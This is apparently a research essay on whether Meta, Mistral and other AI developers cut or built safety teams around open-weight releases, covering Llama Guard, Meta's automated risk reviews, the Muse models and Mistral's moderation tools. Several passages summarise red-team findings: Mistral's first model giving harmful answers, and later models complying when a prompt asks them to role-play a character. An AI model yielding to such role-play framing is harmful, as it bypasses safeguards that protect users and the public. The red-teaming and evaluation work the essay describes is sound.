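| November 2022 | Meta announces 11,000 layoffs | |
| February 2023 | Meta forms its generative AI group | Llama 1 |
| March 2023 | Meta announces 10,000 more layoffs | |
| July 2023 | | Llama 2 |
| November 2023 | Meta disperses RAI | |
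| December 2023 | | Purple Llama |

The first three changes came before Llama 1, so Llama users' help in finding flaws could not have been Meta's reason for making them. Meta could have expected such help, since its remarks about OPT-175B show that it was familiar with the idea. But that would be a strange reason to disband a team that reviewed features on Facebook and Instagram.

The 2023 layoffs are harder to interpret. Meta announced them a month after releasing Llama 1, when it had little experience of what the model's users would contribute, and it cut jobs throughout the company. Only the team's dispersal clearly came after Meta had a large community around its models and had publicly argued for relying on it.

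### Purple Llama

On 7 December 2023, nineteen days after the news of the team's dispersal, Meta launched Purple Llama, a collection of free safety tools for developers. The name comes from cybersecurity, where a purple team combines red teaming with defence. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) introduced two new tools.

Llama Guard is a model that checks another model's inputs and outputs and flags text that may be harmful. A business running a chatbot can use it to block a dangerous request or stop a harmful answer before the customer sees it. CyberSec Eval is a set of tests that measure how often a model suggests insecure code and how readily it helps with cyberattacks. Meta's first results showed meaningful risks of both kinds.

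The launch of Purple Llama is evidence of continued investment. Meta's security experts helped design the tests, and the company trained Llama Guard and published its methods. *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2023) promised more tools in the near future but gave no figures for staff or spending, so the launch does not show whether Meta's total safety effort was rising or falling.

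The launch date also doesn't show what RAI's former members did in their new jobs. Meta is unlikely to have trained a model, designed a set of security tests and recruited partners in nineteen days, so most of the work must have come before Meta dispersed the team. The two announcements do not name the teams that built the tools. Some people from RAI may have contributed, but the launch date alone is no reason to think so.

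Purple Llama makes deployers responsible for some of the work. Meta recommended that developers filter all model inputs and outputs, using rules suited to their own application. Each business has to install Llama Guard and pay for the computing power it uses. The list of partners reflects this division of responsibility, as it consists largely of companies such as Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle.

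But before December, a business that ran its own copy of Llama and wanted a filter had to find or build one. By releasing Llama Guard, Meta took on some of that work rather than handing off its own. The release would support the critics' claim only if Meta had then put less safety training into its models because a filter was available. Meta released Llama 2 five months before the filter, so only later models could be examples.

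Meta also invited the wider community to help, writing that the people building AI systems "can't address the challenges of AI in a vacuum", and it published the tools under permissive licences so that others could adapt them. In an early response, *Announcing Purple Llama*, Willison pointed out that the accompanying guide for developers mentioned prompt injection only once and described it incorrectly. (In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page, so that the model follows them.) His response showed that outsiders could find errors in the official guide, though only Meta could correct them.

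Meta invested in Purple Llama but also relied on others to use it. The project did not replace RAI. Developers could use its tools to block harmful answers or test models for insecure code, but the tools would not reveal whether Facebook was showing housing ads to some groups more than others.

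## Meta's later reorganizations, 2024 to 2026

In 2025 Meta cut more than 100 of the people who reviewed new product features for risk. Meta said software had taken over much of their work, so the critics' claim about community oversight explains the cuts poorly. By 2026 Meta had separate teams testing its most advanced models for dangerous abilities. These teams seem to support the critics' claim more, because Meta publicised its stricter safety work just as it withheld the weights of its best model, after years of publishing weights. But six months later Meta published the weights of an updated version, after giving it extra safety training.

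### Automating product risk review

For years, Meta's risk reviewers had to approve new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before they reached billions of users. The reviewers checked whether a feature might breach people's privacy, harm children or help spread toxic content. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported internal plans to automate up to 90% of these assessments.

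Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases, an AI system instantly returns a decision that lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself then confirms that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default, and the product team decides whether to ask for a review. Meta therefore replaced some reviewers' labour with software and also gave product teams a decision that reviewers used to make, a loss of authority that headcount figures wouldn't show.

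Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the aim was to simplify decisions and empower product teams. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that people still handled novel and complex issues. Internal documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for youth risk, violent content, falsehoods and AI safety, which are hard to describe as low-risk. In the documents, "AI safety" probably meant the risks of AI features in Meta's apps, not model testing.

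Zvika Krieger, who directed the Responsible Innovation team until 2022, accepted that some automation could streamline reviews. But he pointed out that most engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, was more favourable. She thought automation could reduce duplicated work and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need it, provided people checked the results.

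A made-up example shows how much work such a system could save. Suppose reviewers assess 1,000 projects a year, averaging one day each, and the company automates 900 of those assessments. The remaining 100 are the hardest and take three days each, or 300 days. Auditing a tenth of the automated decisions takes reviewers another 90 days. Their workload falls from 1,000 days to 390, so the company could dismiss more than half of them and still complete all the planned reviews and audits. Whether users are as safe as before depends on how many mistakes there are in the 810 decisions that nobody checks.

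Outsiders cannot do this work before a launch, but they do examine the product afterward. One former employee told NPR that faster reviews seemed almost self-defeating, because outsiders scrutinize every new Meta product so closely and regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously. The employee saw the outsiders' success as a reason for Meta to look harder itself. Meta could instead have taken it as a reason to leave the job to them, but neither Protti nor the company cited outside scrutiny as a reason for the change.

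The law kept some of the old process in place. A 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission has required Meta to carry out privacy reviews, though the company evidently did not think people had to do all of them. Decisions for users in the European Union stayed with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

### The cuts of October 2025 and 2026

Meta made two easily confused cuts in October 2025. The larger removed about 600 jobs from Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). According to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*, Meta had divided MSL into four teams two months earlier. TBD Lab, under chief AI officer Alexandr Wang, developed the company's main language models, and FAIR did fundamental research. The other two handled products and infrastructure, so none was a safety team.

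The October cuts spared TBD Lab but affected the rest of the organisation. Wang told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to reach a decision and that each person would have more responsibility. Some of the 600 may have worked on safety, since Meta had named FAIR in 2023 as part of the foundation for its responsible AI work. But the total does not show how many did, and Wang's reason for the cuts would apply to any kind of work.

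The smaller cut removed more than 100 jobs from the risk review organisation, which checked products for privacy problems and legal compliance. Protti told staff that Meta had moved from manual reviews to a more automated process and needed fewer people in some areas. This followed from the plan that NPR had described in May. Meta openly replaced safety staff with automation, and a closed developer with the same software could have made the same cut.

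In 2026 Meta cut about a tenth of its workforce. That figure also doesn't show how many safety staff lost their jobs. If the cut had been equal across teams, a safety team of 50 would have lost about five people. To connect such a loss to open weights, critics would have to show that Meta cut the people who test and train models for safety at a higher rate than other staff.

### New teams for model safety

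MSL did gain model safety specialists, including the preparedness and AI security teams that wrote the Muse Spark 1.1 report. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which took effect in April 2026, sets out who is in charge of such work. It is a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

A Director of Alignment and Risk runs the risk assessments, prepares the public reports, and can demand more testing or stronger safeguards before a release. That is more formal power than RAI ever had. The chief AI officer must give the director enough staff, money and computing power to do the job to a high standard, but Meta gives no figures.

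The weakness of this arrangement is that the director answers to the chief AI officer, who also approves releases. In August 2025 that officer was Wang, who also led the lab building the models. Meta partly addresses this conflict of interest by withholding some tests from the people who train the models, so that they cannot train a model to pass them, even by accident. The board's new power over safety criteria, which Meta announced in August 2026, also provides a check on the chief AI officer.

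The teams' names don't show whether Meta hired new people or moved existing staff, possibly including former members of RAI. The teams also don't make up for the loss of the product reviewers, who did a different job.

### Virtue AI

Meta's most visible attempt to add safety staff lasted about three months. In June 2026, it hired three founders and other employees of Virtue AI, an AI security startup. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI*, reported that the founders would stress-test Meta's AI safety protocols and help improve them.

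The three were Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo. According to *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026), a Korean news report, Meta said it hired them because it served billions of people and was developing advanced AI agents, so its systems had to stay reliable and trustworthy. Some of the hiring may not have been for safety. Song, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, became vice president of AI research, and *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026) reported Song's interest in making agents economically valuable.

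Virtue had previously worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and NIST, the US standards agency. Meta brought outside safety experts in-house by hiring from Virtue, which is the reverse of what the critics describe. The hiring may also have reduced the outside help available to other developers.

*Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reported on 2 October that Meta was letting the Virtue employees go. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, attributed the decision to clashing work styles and said "the arrangement didn't work out as planned". He added that MSL remained focused on safety, alignment and the risks of the most advanced models.

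Of all these cuts, this one most clearly affected model safety. The timing looks bad because Meta published the weights of its most capable open model thirteen days later, but it had promised that release in August, when the Virtue staff were still there. Stone blamed a failed working relationship, which has nothing to do with outside scrutiny. That is one side's account, and the people who left might describe it differently. Even if Stone was right, Meta lost expertise it had thought worth hiring, and a general statement that MSL cares about safety doesn't show that anyone replaced the people who left.

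### Closing and reopening Muse

Meta released Muse Spark, MSL's first public model, in April 2026 without publishing its weights. Wang said that safety checks had made it unsuitable for open release. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) noted that Zuckerberg promised new open-source models in the Muse family on the same day.

Under Meta's framework, a model could be safe enough to release as a closed model but not as an open one. Meta first tests the model without safeguards and rates its risk. If the rating is high, Meta may release the model only after showing that safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. It has to consider attackers who can send the model cleverly worded requests and, if the model is open, those who can retrain it to stop refusing.

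Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called this framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" than the previous one, which is only partly true. The main test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Now a model need only "substantially contribute" to one, so the rules should cover more models. But Meta also made the consequences milder, replacing "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models and "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" for critical-risk ones. These milder rules are more useful for closed models, whose safeguards are harder to remove.

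Safety may not have been Meta's only reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. As The Decoder observed, Zuckerberg had already suggested in his 2025 letter on superintelligence that Meta would keep its most advanced AI to itself, months before anyone could have tested the finished model. Meta also had commercial reasons to change course. Its open Llama models had met with a middling reception, and a company can charge more easily for a model that customers cannot download.

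Meta has since released two Muse language models with open weights.

| Model | Release | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | Closed at first, then open from 15 October as Muse Spark Open |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Open |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Closed, with no decision on opening at launch |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Closed |

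Muse Glimmer is much smaller than Muse Spark. Meta trained it by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, and designed it to run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) describes the release mainly as a way to get Meta's AI onto hardware that the company does not control. If Patience is right, Meta's decisions to open or close its models may have little to do with the cost of safety work.

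PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark Open is the model Meta had launched as a closed model ten weeks earlier. Meta had released a more capable model, Muse Wonder, three days before the open release, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026).

Meta said that it had evaluated Muse Spark Open itself under its framework, by then called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and that the model met the thresholds for release. The company did not name any outside testers in the announcement, but outside experts may have been involved, since Zuckerberg had said in September that MSL engaged independent evaluators in several areas. Meta published detailed results with the weights but promised the full evaluation report for later, so people could download the model before they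 could read Meta's complete account of its safety. Nolan's account of the Muse Glimmer launch does not mention safety tests.

### Why did safety work increase?

Meta's published safety work grew between the release of Llama 4 in April 2025 and that of Muse Spark a year later. The company named responsible officials, added tests for whether a model might escape human control, and promised a report with each major release. One would expect this growth if Meta had done less safety work while it relied on the community and then stopped relying on it. But almost everything else changed in the same year, so the growth could have other causes. A later comparison, between the closed and open versions of Muse Spark 1.2, involves far fewer other differences.

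| | Llama 4 to Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.2, closed to open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Open to closed | Closed to open |
| Capability | Much higher | About the same |
| Law | New rules took effect | Little change |
| Leadership | Wang and MSL took over | Same leaders, but Virtue staff left |
| Safety work | More rules and reports | Additional safety training |

When Meta reopened the model, it trained the open version further, citing the risks of open weights. This suggests that closing the model was not what made Meta work harder on safety, since reopening it should then have let the company do less. The framework also gives Meta more work when it opens a model, even though Meta expects the broader community to inspect open models independently. When Meta considers publishing weights, it must train the model specifically on dangerous subjects to see how capable an attacker could make it.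 It must also update its safety report when a closed model becomes open.

The comparison covers only one model, and Meta has not said how many people or how much time the extra training took. The ten-week gap does not show how long it took, because Meta also spent that period adapting the model to run on other companies' hardware. A closed model also needs some work that an open one does not, such as monitoring live traffic, which Meta does for Muse Spark. The evidence therefore shows more work before an open release, but not necessarily more work overall.

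If Wang's account is accurate, Meta kept the model closed in April because of what its safety checks had found, so the decision to close it cannot have prompted the checks.

Meta said it adopted the new approach because more advanced models require more advanced safety work, and because Muse Spark's ability to reason made it possible to train the model on the reasons behind safety rules as well as the rules themselves. It also said that its standards apply to both open and closed models.

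Under the framework's hacking tests, a more capable model can automatically require more testing, whether or not Meta publishes its weights. Meta starts with simple challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, testing can stop. If it does better in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and has to run harder tests, such as breaking into a realistic company network.

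New laws are also a plausible cause. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new frontier models and protect employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Three months later, Meta added whistleblower protections to its framework and promised regular reports. It also adopted the law's threshold for a frontier model, 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations during training, as one of its own criteria. Meta seems to have had the law in mind, though it promised a public description of how its models should behave, which the law does not require.

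The law may not have covered Muse Spark itself. Basic training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of one). Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion at a time, so Meta would have needed about 400 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That is more than ten times the roughly 30 trillion it reported for Llama 4. This is only a rough estimate because later stages of training add to the total, but it suggests that Meta may have applied its framework to Muse Spark because of what the model could do, rather than because California required it to.

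The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, which a model like Muse Spark Open would reach with about 40 trillion tokens. The Act excuses open-source models from some paperwork, but Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that this exemption does not cover frontier models. Muse Spark Open might not qualify anyway, because its licence restricts commercial use. Meta was therefore unlikely to avoid these duties by publishing the weights. Neither law explains why the open version got more safety training than the closed one.

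Leadership is the hardest cause to isolate. Wang arrived in 2025, before the new framework and the named safety officials, and a new leader building a lab from scratch might well have introduced both. But Meta had promised a framework at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024 and published its first in February 2025, before Wang arrived and while it was still releasing its main models openly. So Meta did not need new leadership or a closed model to start writing such rules.

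Muse Glimmer could help separate capability from the other causes. It is far smaller than Muse Spark 1.2 and has open weights, but Meta released both under the same leaders and laws. If Meta's records showed that it tested Glimmer much less than Muse Spark Open, capability would be the likely reason, since both have open weights. If Meta tested them about equally, a general policy set by its leaders or lawyers would be more likely.

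## Mistral's own safety work

Mistral had few safety staff to cut when it released its first model in September 2023, so the question for Mistral, unlike Meta, is whether it built a safety team as it grew. By 2026 it had one, along with moderation tools for its own services and a safety classifier for people who run downloaded models. But it has not said how large the team is, and it missed the deadline it had agreed to for publishing a safety framework. Nothing suggests that Mistral ever cut its safety work, but it may have built less than it would have if it had kept its models closed. Substituting community oversight for internal work in this way is much harder to detect than cuts to an existing team.

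### The first model and the 178 prompts

After the release, Röttger compiled a list of 178 questions on subjects such as violence, suicide, illegal drugs and discrimination, along with the model's answers, and 404 Media ran its own tests. The model readily answered many of the questions, but its refusals followed no clear pattern. It gave seven steps for attacking a woman in the street, yet declined to explain how to beat a wife and suggested a therapist. One answer was that barring Jewish people from higher education would be wrong, but another listed benefits of ethnic cleansing in the Yugoslav wars. The refusals probably came from cautious answers in its training text, since Mistral said the model had no moderation mechanism.

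A test like this can quickly show that a model lacks reliable safeguards, because a handful of harmful answers is enough. It does not show how much danger the model added, or how often ordinary users would get such answers, since few of them ask these questions. Supporters of open models could argue, as 404 Media acknowledged, that the information was already online. The outlet countered that a Google search for how to kill one's wife led first to a domestic violence hotline. Measuring the added danger would require comparing what people can do with the model and what they can do with a search engine alone.

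The answers are also weak evidence about staffing, because Mistral may have lacked the people to train the model to refuse, or may have had them and decided against it. Röttger pointed out that Mistral presented its model as an alternative to Llama 2, for which safety had been a key design principle. Meta was also publishing weights and praising outside scrutiny at the time, so openness alone cannot explain why Mistral didn't do this training.

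Mistral's later models refuse forbidden prompts far more often. *Hannibal Mistral*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that two of the company's 2026 models refused 93–97% of such prompts when they were plainly worded, about as many as competing models. The two models complied when the prompt also asked them to play a character. Mistral had probably done much of the missing safety training by then.

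### Moderation tools

In November 2024, Mistral began offering customers the classifier it was already using to moderate Le Chat, its own chatbot. According to Mistral AI, the classifier sorts text into nine categories, including personal information and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. It classifies the latest message in the context of the conversation so far, because that context can change whether a sentence is harmful.

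Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2* (2026) introduced a free successor in March 2026. The successor can read longer conversations and detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. It has eleven categories because Mistral added one for jailbreaks and split "dangerous and criminal content" in two.

Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* explains how businesses that use models on Mistral's servers can apply the classifier to their requests. The business sets a threshold for each category. If the threshold for sexual content is 0.1, a request that scores 0.3 does not reach the model, and a threshold of 1 switches the category off. These guardrails are optional and check only requests. If an innocent-looking question leads to a harmful answer, the business will catch it only by sending the answer to the classifier separately.

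A business running its own copy of a Mistral model could also use the classifier, but it would have to send its customers' messages to Mistral's servers. Many businesses run their own copies to avoid sharing such data. The classifier and its successor therefore mainly protect models that Mistral hosts.

In August 2026, Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) announced a tool for everyone else, an open-weight classifier for text and images that runs on a single graphics card. Mistral AI's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* confirms that there is no version on Mistral's own servers. The operator writes a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message promotes violence, and the classifier produces a raw score for each answer. *Shieldstral* (2026), the technical report, combines the two, here called *y* for "yes" and *n* for "no", into one number:

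score = e<sup>y</sup> / (e<sup>y</sup> + e<sup>n</sup>)

Equal raw scores give 0.5, which is the cut-off. If *y* exceeds *n* by 1, the score is about 0.73, so the answer is yes. An operator can change the policy by rewriting the question, without retraining.

Mistral put considerable work into Shieldstral, training it on about 54 million examples. For some of these, a language model rewrote harmless text to break one policy but not a closely related one, which taught the classifier to tell similar harms apart. Shieldstral averaged an F1 score of 84.9% on text safety benchmarks. F1 falls when a filter misses harmful content or flags harmless content. Shieldstral also scored 91.3% on a test of how well it adapts to different policies, though Mistral designed that test.

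Like Meta's Llama Guard, Shieldstral protects a downloaded model only if the operator installs it. But Mistral's appeal to the community had changed since 2023, when it asked for help with a guardrail it had not built. In 2026 it supplied a classifier and said it would "love to see what the community builds on top of it".

### Child safety

Mistral has also joined an effort led by the child-protection organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human. Mistral AI's *Child abuse prevention* promises that the company will remove abuse material from its training data and test its models throughout development for their ability to produce such material. This work would protect every copy of a model, including downloaded ones. Other promises cover only Mistral's own platforms, where it says it will scan what users type and what models produce, take reports from users and enforce its rules.

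The page also includes a promise of progress reports but no results. One sentence still ends with the placeholder "[insert Thorn resource here]", so the page may not have been checked carefully.

Euronews' *Mistral AI models 60 times more prone to generate child sexual exploitation* (May 2025) reported on tests that the security company Enkrypt AI ran on two of Mistral's Pixtral models. One model complied with a request for help grooming a minor, though it added that this was illegal. The figure of 60 is a ratio to OpenAI's results, so it does not show how often the Pixtral models failed. But a developer that tested for such requests before release should have caught this answer.

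Mistral replied that it had a "zero tolerance policy on child safety", that testing for this risk was essential, that it was working on it with Thorn, and that it would examine the report. Thorn is a chosen partner with expertise in the subject, so this arrangement is closer to Meta's use of outside evaluators than to reliance on volunteers.

| Measure | Models Mistral hosts | Downloaded models |
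|---|---|---|
| 2024 classifier and 2026 successor | Yes, but optional for business customers | Only if the operator sends text to Mistral |
| Shieldstral | No hosted version | Yes, if the operator installs it |
| Child-safety promises on training and testing | Yes | Yes |
| Child-safety promises on scanning and enforcement | Yes | No |

### Who has to follow the rules

Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025), effective 28 November 2025, bans uses such as fraud, hate and weapons development. Mistral can close violators' accounts and report them to the authorities. But the policy doesn't cover Mistral's open models or any product running on a customer's or partner's infrastructure.

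Mistral has since revised the policy. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, called the changes that took effect in June 2026 minor and still recorded the exclusion in July. A September version in ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy* explicitly bans creating malware, which the November 2025 text did not mention.

The exclusion could simply exist because Mistral cannot police what it does not host. Mistral AI's *Terms of Service* for customers of its cloud partners, an older document, says the company has "zero access" to their infrastructure.

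But a company can forbid uses it cannot detect, as Meta did when it banned military use of Llama. Mistral has also set some rules for models it does not host. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) forbid customers from bypassing moderation mechanisms, even on their own infrastructure. Under separate terms, Mistral AI (2026) requires customers who install its audio products to follow the usage policy. So Mistral chose to exclude other installations from the policy.

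The choice is easier to defend for open models than for paying customers. A bank under contract has reason to obey it even if Mistral never checks, because a breach could end up in court. An anonymous downloader has much less to fear. For customers' own installations, then, Mistral seems to have passed part of the duty to deployers. The policy does not mention volunteers. One of its stated principles is that users should be "empowered to define and use available and robust controls".

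### The missing safety framework

Mistral's clearest failure concerns its promise to publish a safety framework for severe risks from its most advanced models. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Mistral among the companies that agreed to do so. According to the law firm Freshfields, the companies also agreed to devote sufficient resources to internal governance and to publish their risk thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025.

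In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed Mistral among six signatories without a framework. Twelve companies had published one, including Meta and Nvidia, so a company could release open weights and still publish a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which ranked Mistral last of nine companies, still recommended in July 2026 that it publish one.

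The institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, also said that Mistral's leaders consistently played down the risks of the most advanced models. If that is right, it explains the missing framework better than reliance on community oversight does, because a company that doubts a danger exists has no need to expect volunteers to deal with it.

European law has not required Mistral to fill the gap. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers of general-purpose models must meet transparency and copyright rules, but that the additional safety duties apply only above the systemic-risk threshold, usually 10<sup>25</sup> training operations. Two pages of Mistral AI's EU documentation, *Mistral Large 3.0* and *Mistral Medium 3.0*, classify the models simply as general-purpose, including an April 2026 version of Medium. Neither page mentions systemic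 risk or states how much computing power the training took.

Mistral has taken some of the steps that apply to all general-purpose models. It runs an online hub with technical documents and has published summaries of its training data. AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B* assessed one of these summaries and gave it a C for transparency, partly because the summary did not list the websites from which Mistral had collected data.

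### The safety team

By November 2024, Mistral was advertising for a safety scientist to attack its language models, find their weaknesses and build safeguards (Mistral AI, *AI Scientist, Safety*, 2024). The advert appeared three days before the company's first moderation classifier, so Mistral was still hiring after at least some of its staff had built that tool.

Welcome to the Jungle's *Mistral Ai*, a company profile from when Mistral had about 280 employees, says that Marie, Mistral's head of applied science, also led the safety team. In March 2026 the company advertised for a dedicated safety lead. The advertisement, *Lead AI Scientist Safety*, describes a team that trains models to behave safely, builds systems to detect misuse, tests AI agents and investigates reports of safety incidents. Investigating those reports fits complementarity if they come from outsiders.

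Job titles are an unreliable guide to who does this work. Mistral AI's *Model Behavior Architect, Safety*, a July 2026 advertisement for a job on the safety team, describes mostly general work on model quality and never mentions misuse. The Org's *Louis Martin* profiles a Mistral research scientist who had been technical lead for AI safety at Meta, where he worked on Llama. His title at Mistral does not mention safety, although he may well still work on it.

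The Shieldstral report lists eleven core contributors, including Guillaume Lample, a Mistral co-founder, and Pierre Stock, an AI scientist and observability lead. The eleven make up at most 1.4% of the more than 800 employees Mistral reports on its careers page. This share is not an estimate of the safety team's size, because some contributors may belong to other teams and some safety staff may have worked on other projects. The adverts do not state the team's size or budget, or whether its lead can delay a release.

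## How other developers treated their safety teams

Closed developers broke up safety teams too. Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team in March 2023, and OpenAI ended its Superalignment team in May 2024. Both companies said safety work would go better inside their other teams, and Meta gave the same reason for dispersing RAI. No cut to a safety team is publicly known at DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai or Moonshot, the main Chinese developers of open-weight models, though outsiders know little about their staff. The comparison gives little support to the critics' explanation, but it covers too few companies to rule it out for any one of them.

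### Microsoft

Microsoft's ethics and society team turned the company's general AI principles into rules for particular products. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reported that the team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers.

A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven people on Microsoft's ethics and society team. In a meeting, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, said Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed", and that much of the team would therefore move elsewhere, according to audio obtained by Platformer. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined, but he said the team was "evolving" and would not disappear. On 6 March 2023, the remaining members learned that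 Microsoft was eliminating the team, during layoffs of 10,000 people across the company.

Montgomery blamed the rush to launch products. He was talking to his own staff, so his explanation is better evidence than a press release. The models were OpenAI's, and outsiders could not download their weights, so Microsoft could not rely on a community like the one Meta describes.

The team mostly reviewed products for risks. In 2022 it warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text, could imitate living artists almost perfectly if a user typed an artist's name and a medium such as painting. It suggested blocking those names or setting up a marketplace for the artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several countries, but Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the team's concerns. The warning came from people who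 could examine the product before its release, as RAI and Meta's risk reviewers could.

In *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), the head of Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote that the final cut to the company's AI ethics team affected seven people, and that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. Microsoft had already moved other members of the team into user research and design teams, and had invested in the team behind the service that sells OpenAI's models to businesses. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, wondered whether the company had decided that it could focus too much on AI ethics, but the figures for the rest of its staff suggest otherwise.

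Microsoft's responsible AI team had more than 400 people by the end of 2023, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024). More than half worked on responsible AI full time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024). That means the number of full-time staff rose from 129 to at least 200, an increase about ten times the size of the final cut.

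Some of the new members were existing employees who took on responsible AI duties, so the gain overstates how many people Microsoft hired for this work. *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, estimated that the members' work amounted to about 300 full-time jobs, or at most 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce. By that estimate, the commitment was small relative to the company's AI business, but that doesn't mean it was shrinking.

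Growth elsewhere at Microsoft also may not have replaced what the team did. One employee told Platformer that the closure left a gap in the overall design of AI products. Microsoft's total for responsible AI staff combines people in policy, engineering, research and sales, so it could rise even if fewer people were reviewing whole products before launch.

Microsoft's more recent figures measure work instead of staff. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), Microsoft said its AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about one and a half times as many as in 2024. Over roughly the same period, it worked with ten outside firms on general testing and with another eight firms and government institutes on severe risks such as biological weapons. So Microsoft did more of its own testing while also using outsiders, as complementarity predicts.

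Software may handle some of the extra work. Microsoft employees now answer a few factual questions about a planned AI release, and the system automatically assigns the relevant safety requirements. This resembles the questionnaire Meta introduced in 2025, though Microsoft also reported that experts gave guidance on nearly 2,500 generative AI cases in the year to June 2026. Automated reviews can therefore be useful even to developers that don't release open weights.

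### OpenAI

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them within the company.

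The team had been short of resources long before it closed. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said that it never received anything close to the promised share and that managers routinely refused its requests for more chips. Most said these problems worsened after Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but one said the team had faced them from the beginning.

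OpenAI never told the team how it would spread the promised computing power over the four years. Suppose the company had secured 100 units by July 2023. Under one reading of the promise, the team would get 20 units every year, and under another it would get 5. Under a third, it would get only 1 or 2 units in each of the first three years and most of the total in the last. OpenAI could then have supplied almost nothing in the first year and still claimed to be on schedule. A reduction in headcount would not have been needed to weaken the team, since 25 researchers can do much less safety work without enough chips.

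According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its research teams. Leike accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that safety work had to keep pace with each new model, and emphasized testing models under development over theorizing about future ones. If OpenAI followed that plan, it moved effort from long-term research to model testing.

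It is unclear whether OpenAI's safety staff grew elsewhere. Weeks later, Fortune (2024) reported that Altman would lead a new Safety and Security Committee, which would make recommendations on critical decisions across the company. Such a committee adds oversight but few researchers. Researchers also kept leaving, and Fortune (2024) named eight who had gone by August, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. OpenAI lost expertise even though it had reassigned the team rather than dismissing it.

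OpenAI's next closure, of its mission alignment team, is weaker evidence of a safety cut, despite the team's name. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI had created the team in September 2024 to promote its mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. TechCrunch's February 2026 account, reposted on the website Ftrain, described the team's job as communicating that mission to the public and to OpenAI's employees. That work differs from testing models or training them to behave safely.

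In August 2026, OpenAI disputed a Financial Times report that it had shut its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) summarised the report and later added OpenAI's reply, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said specialists in cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

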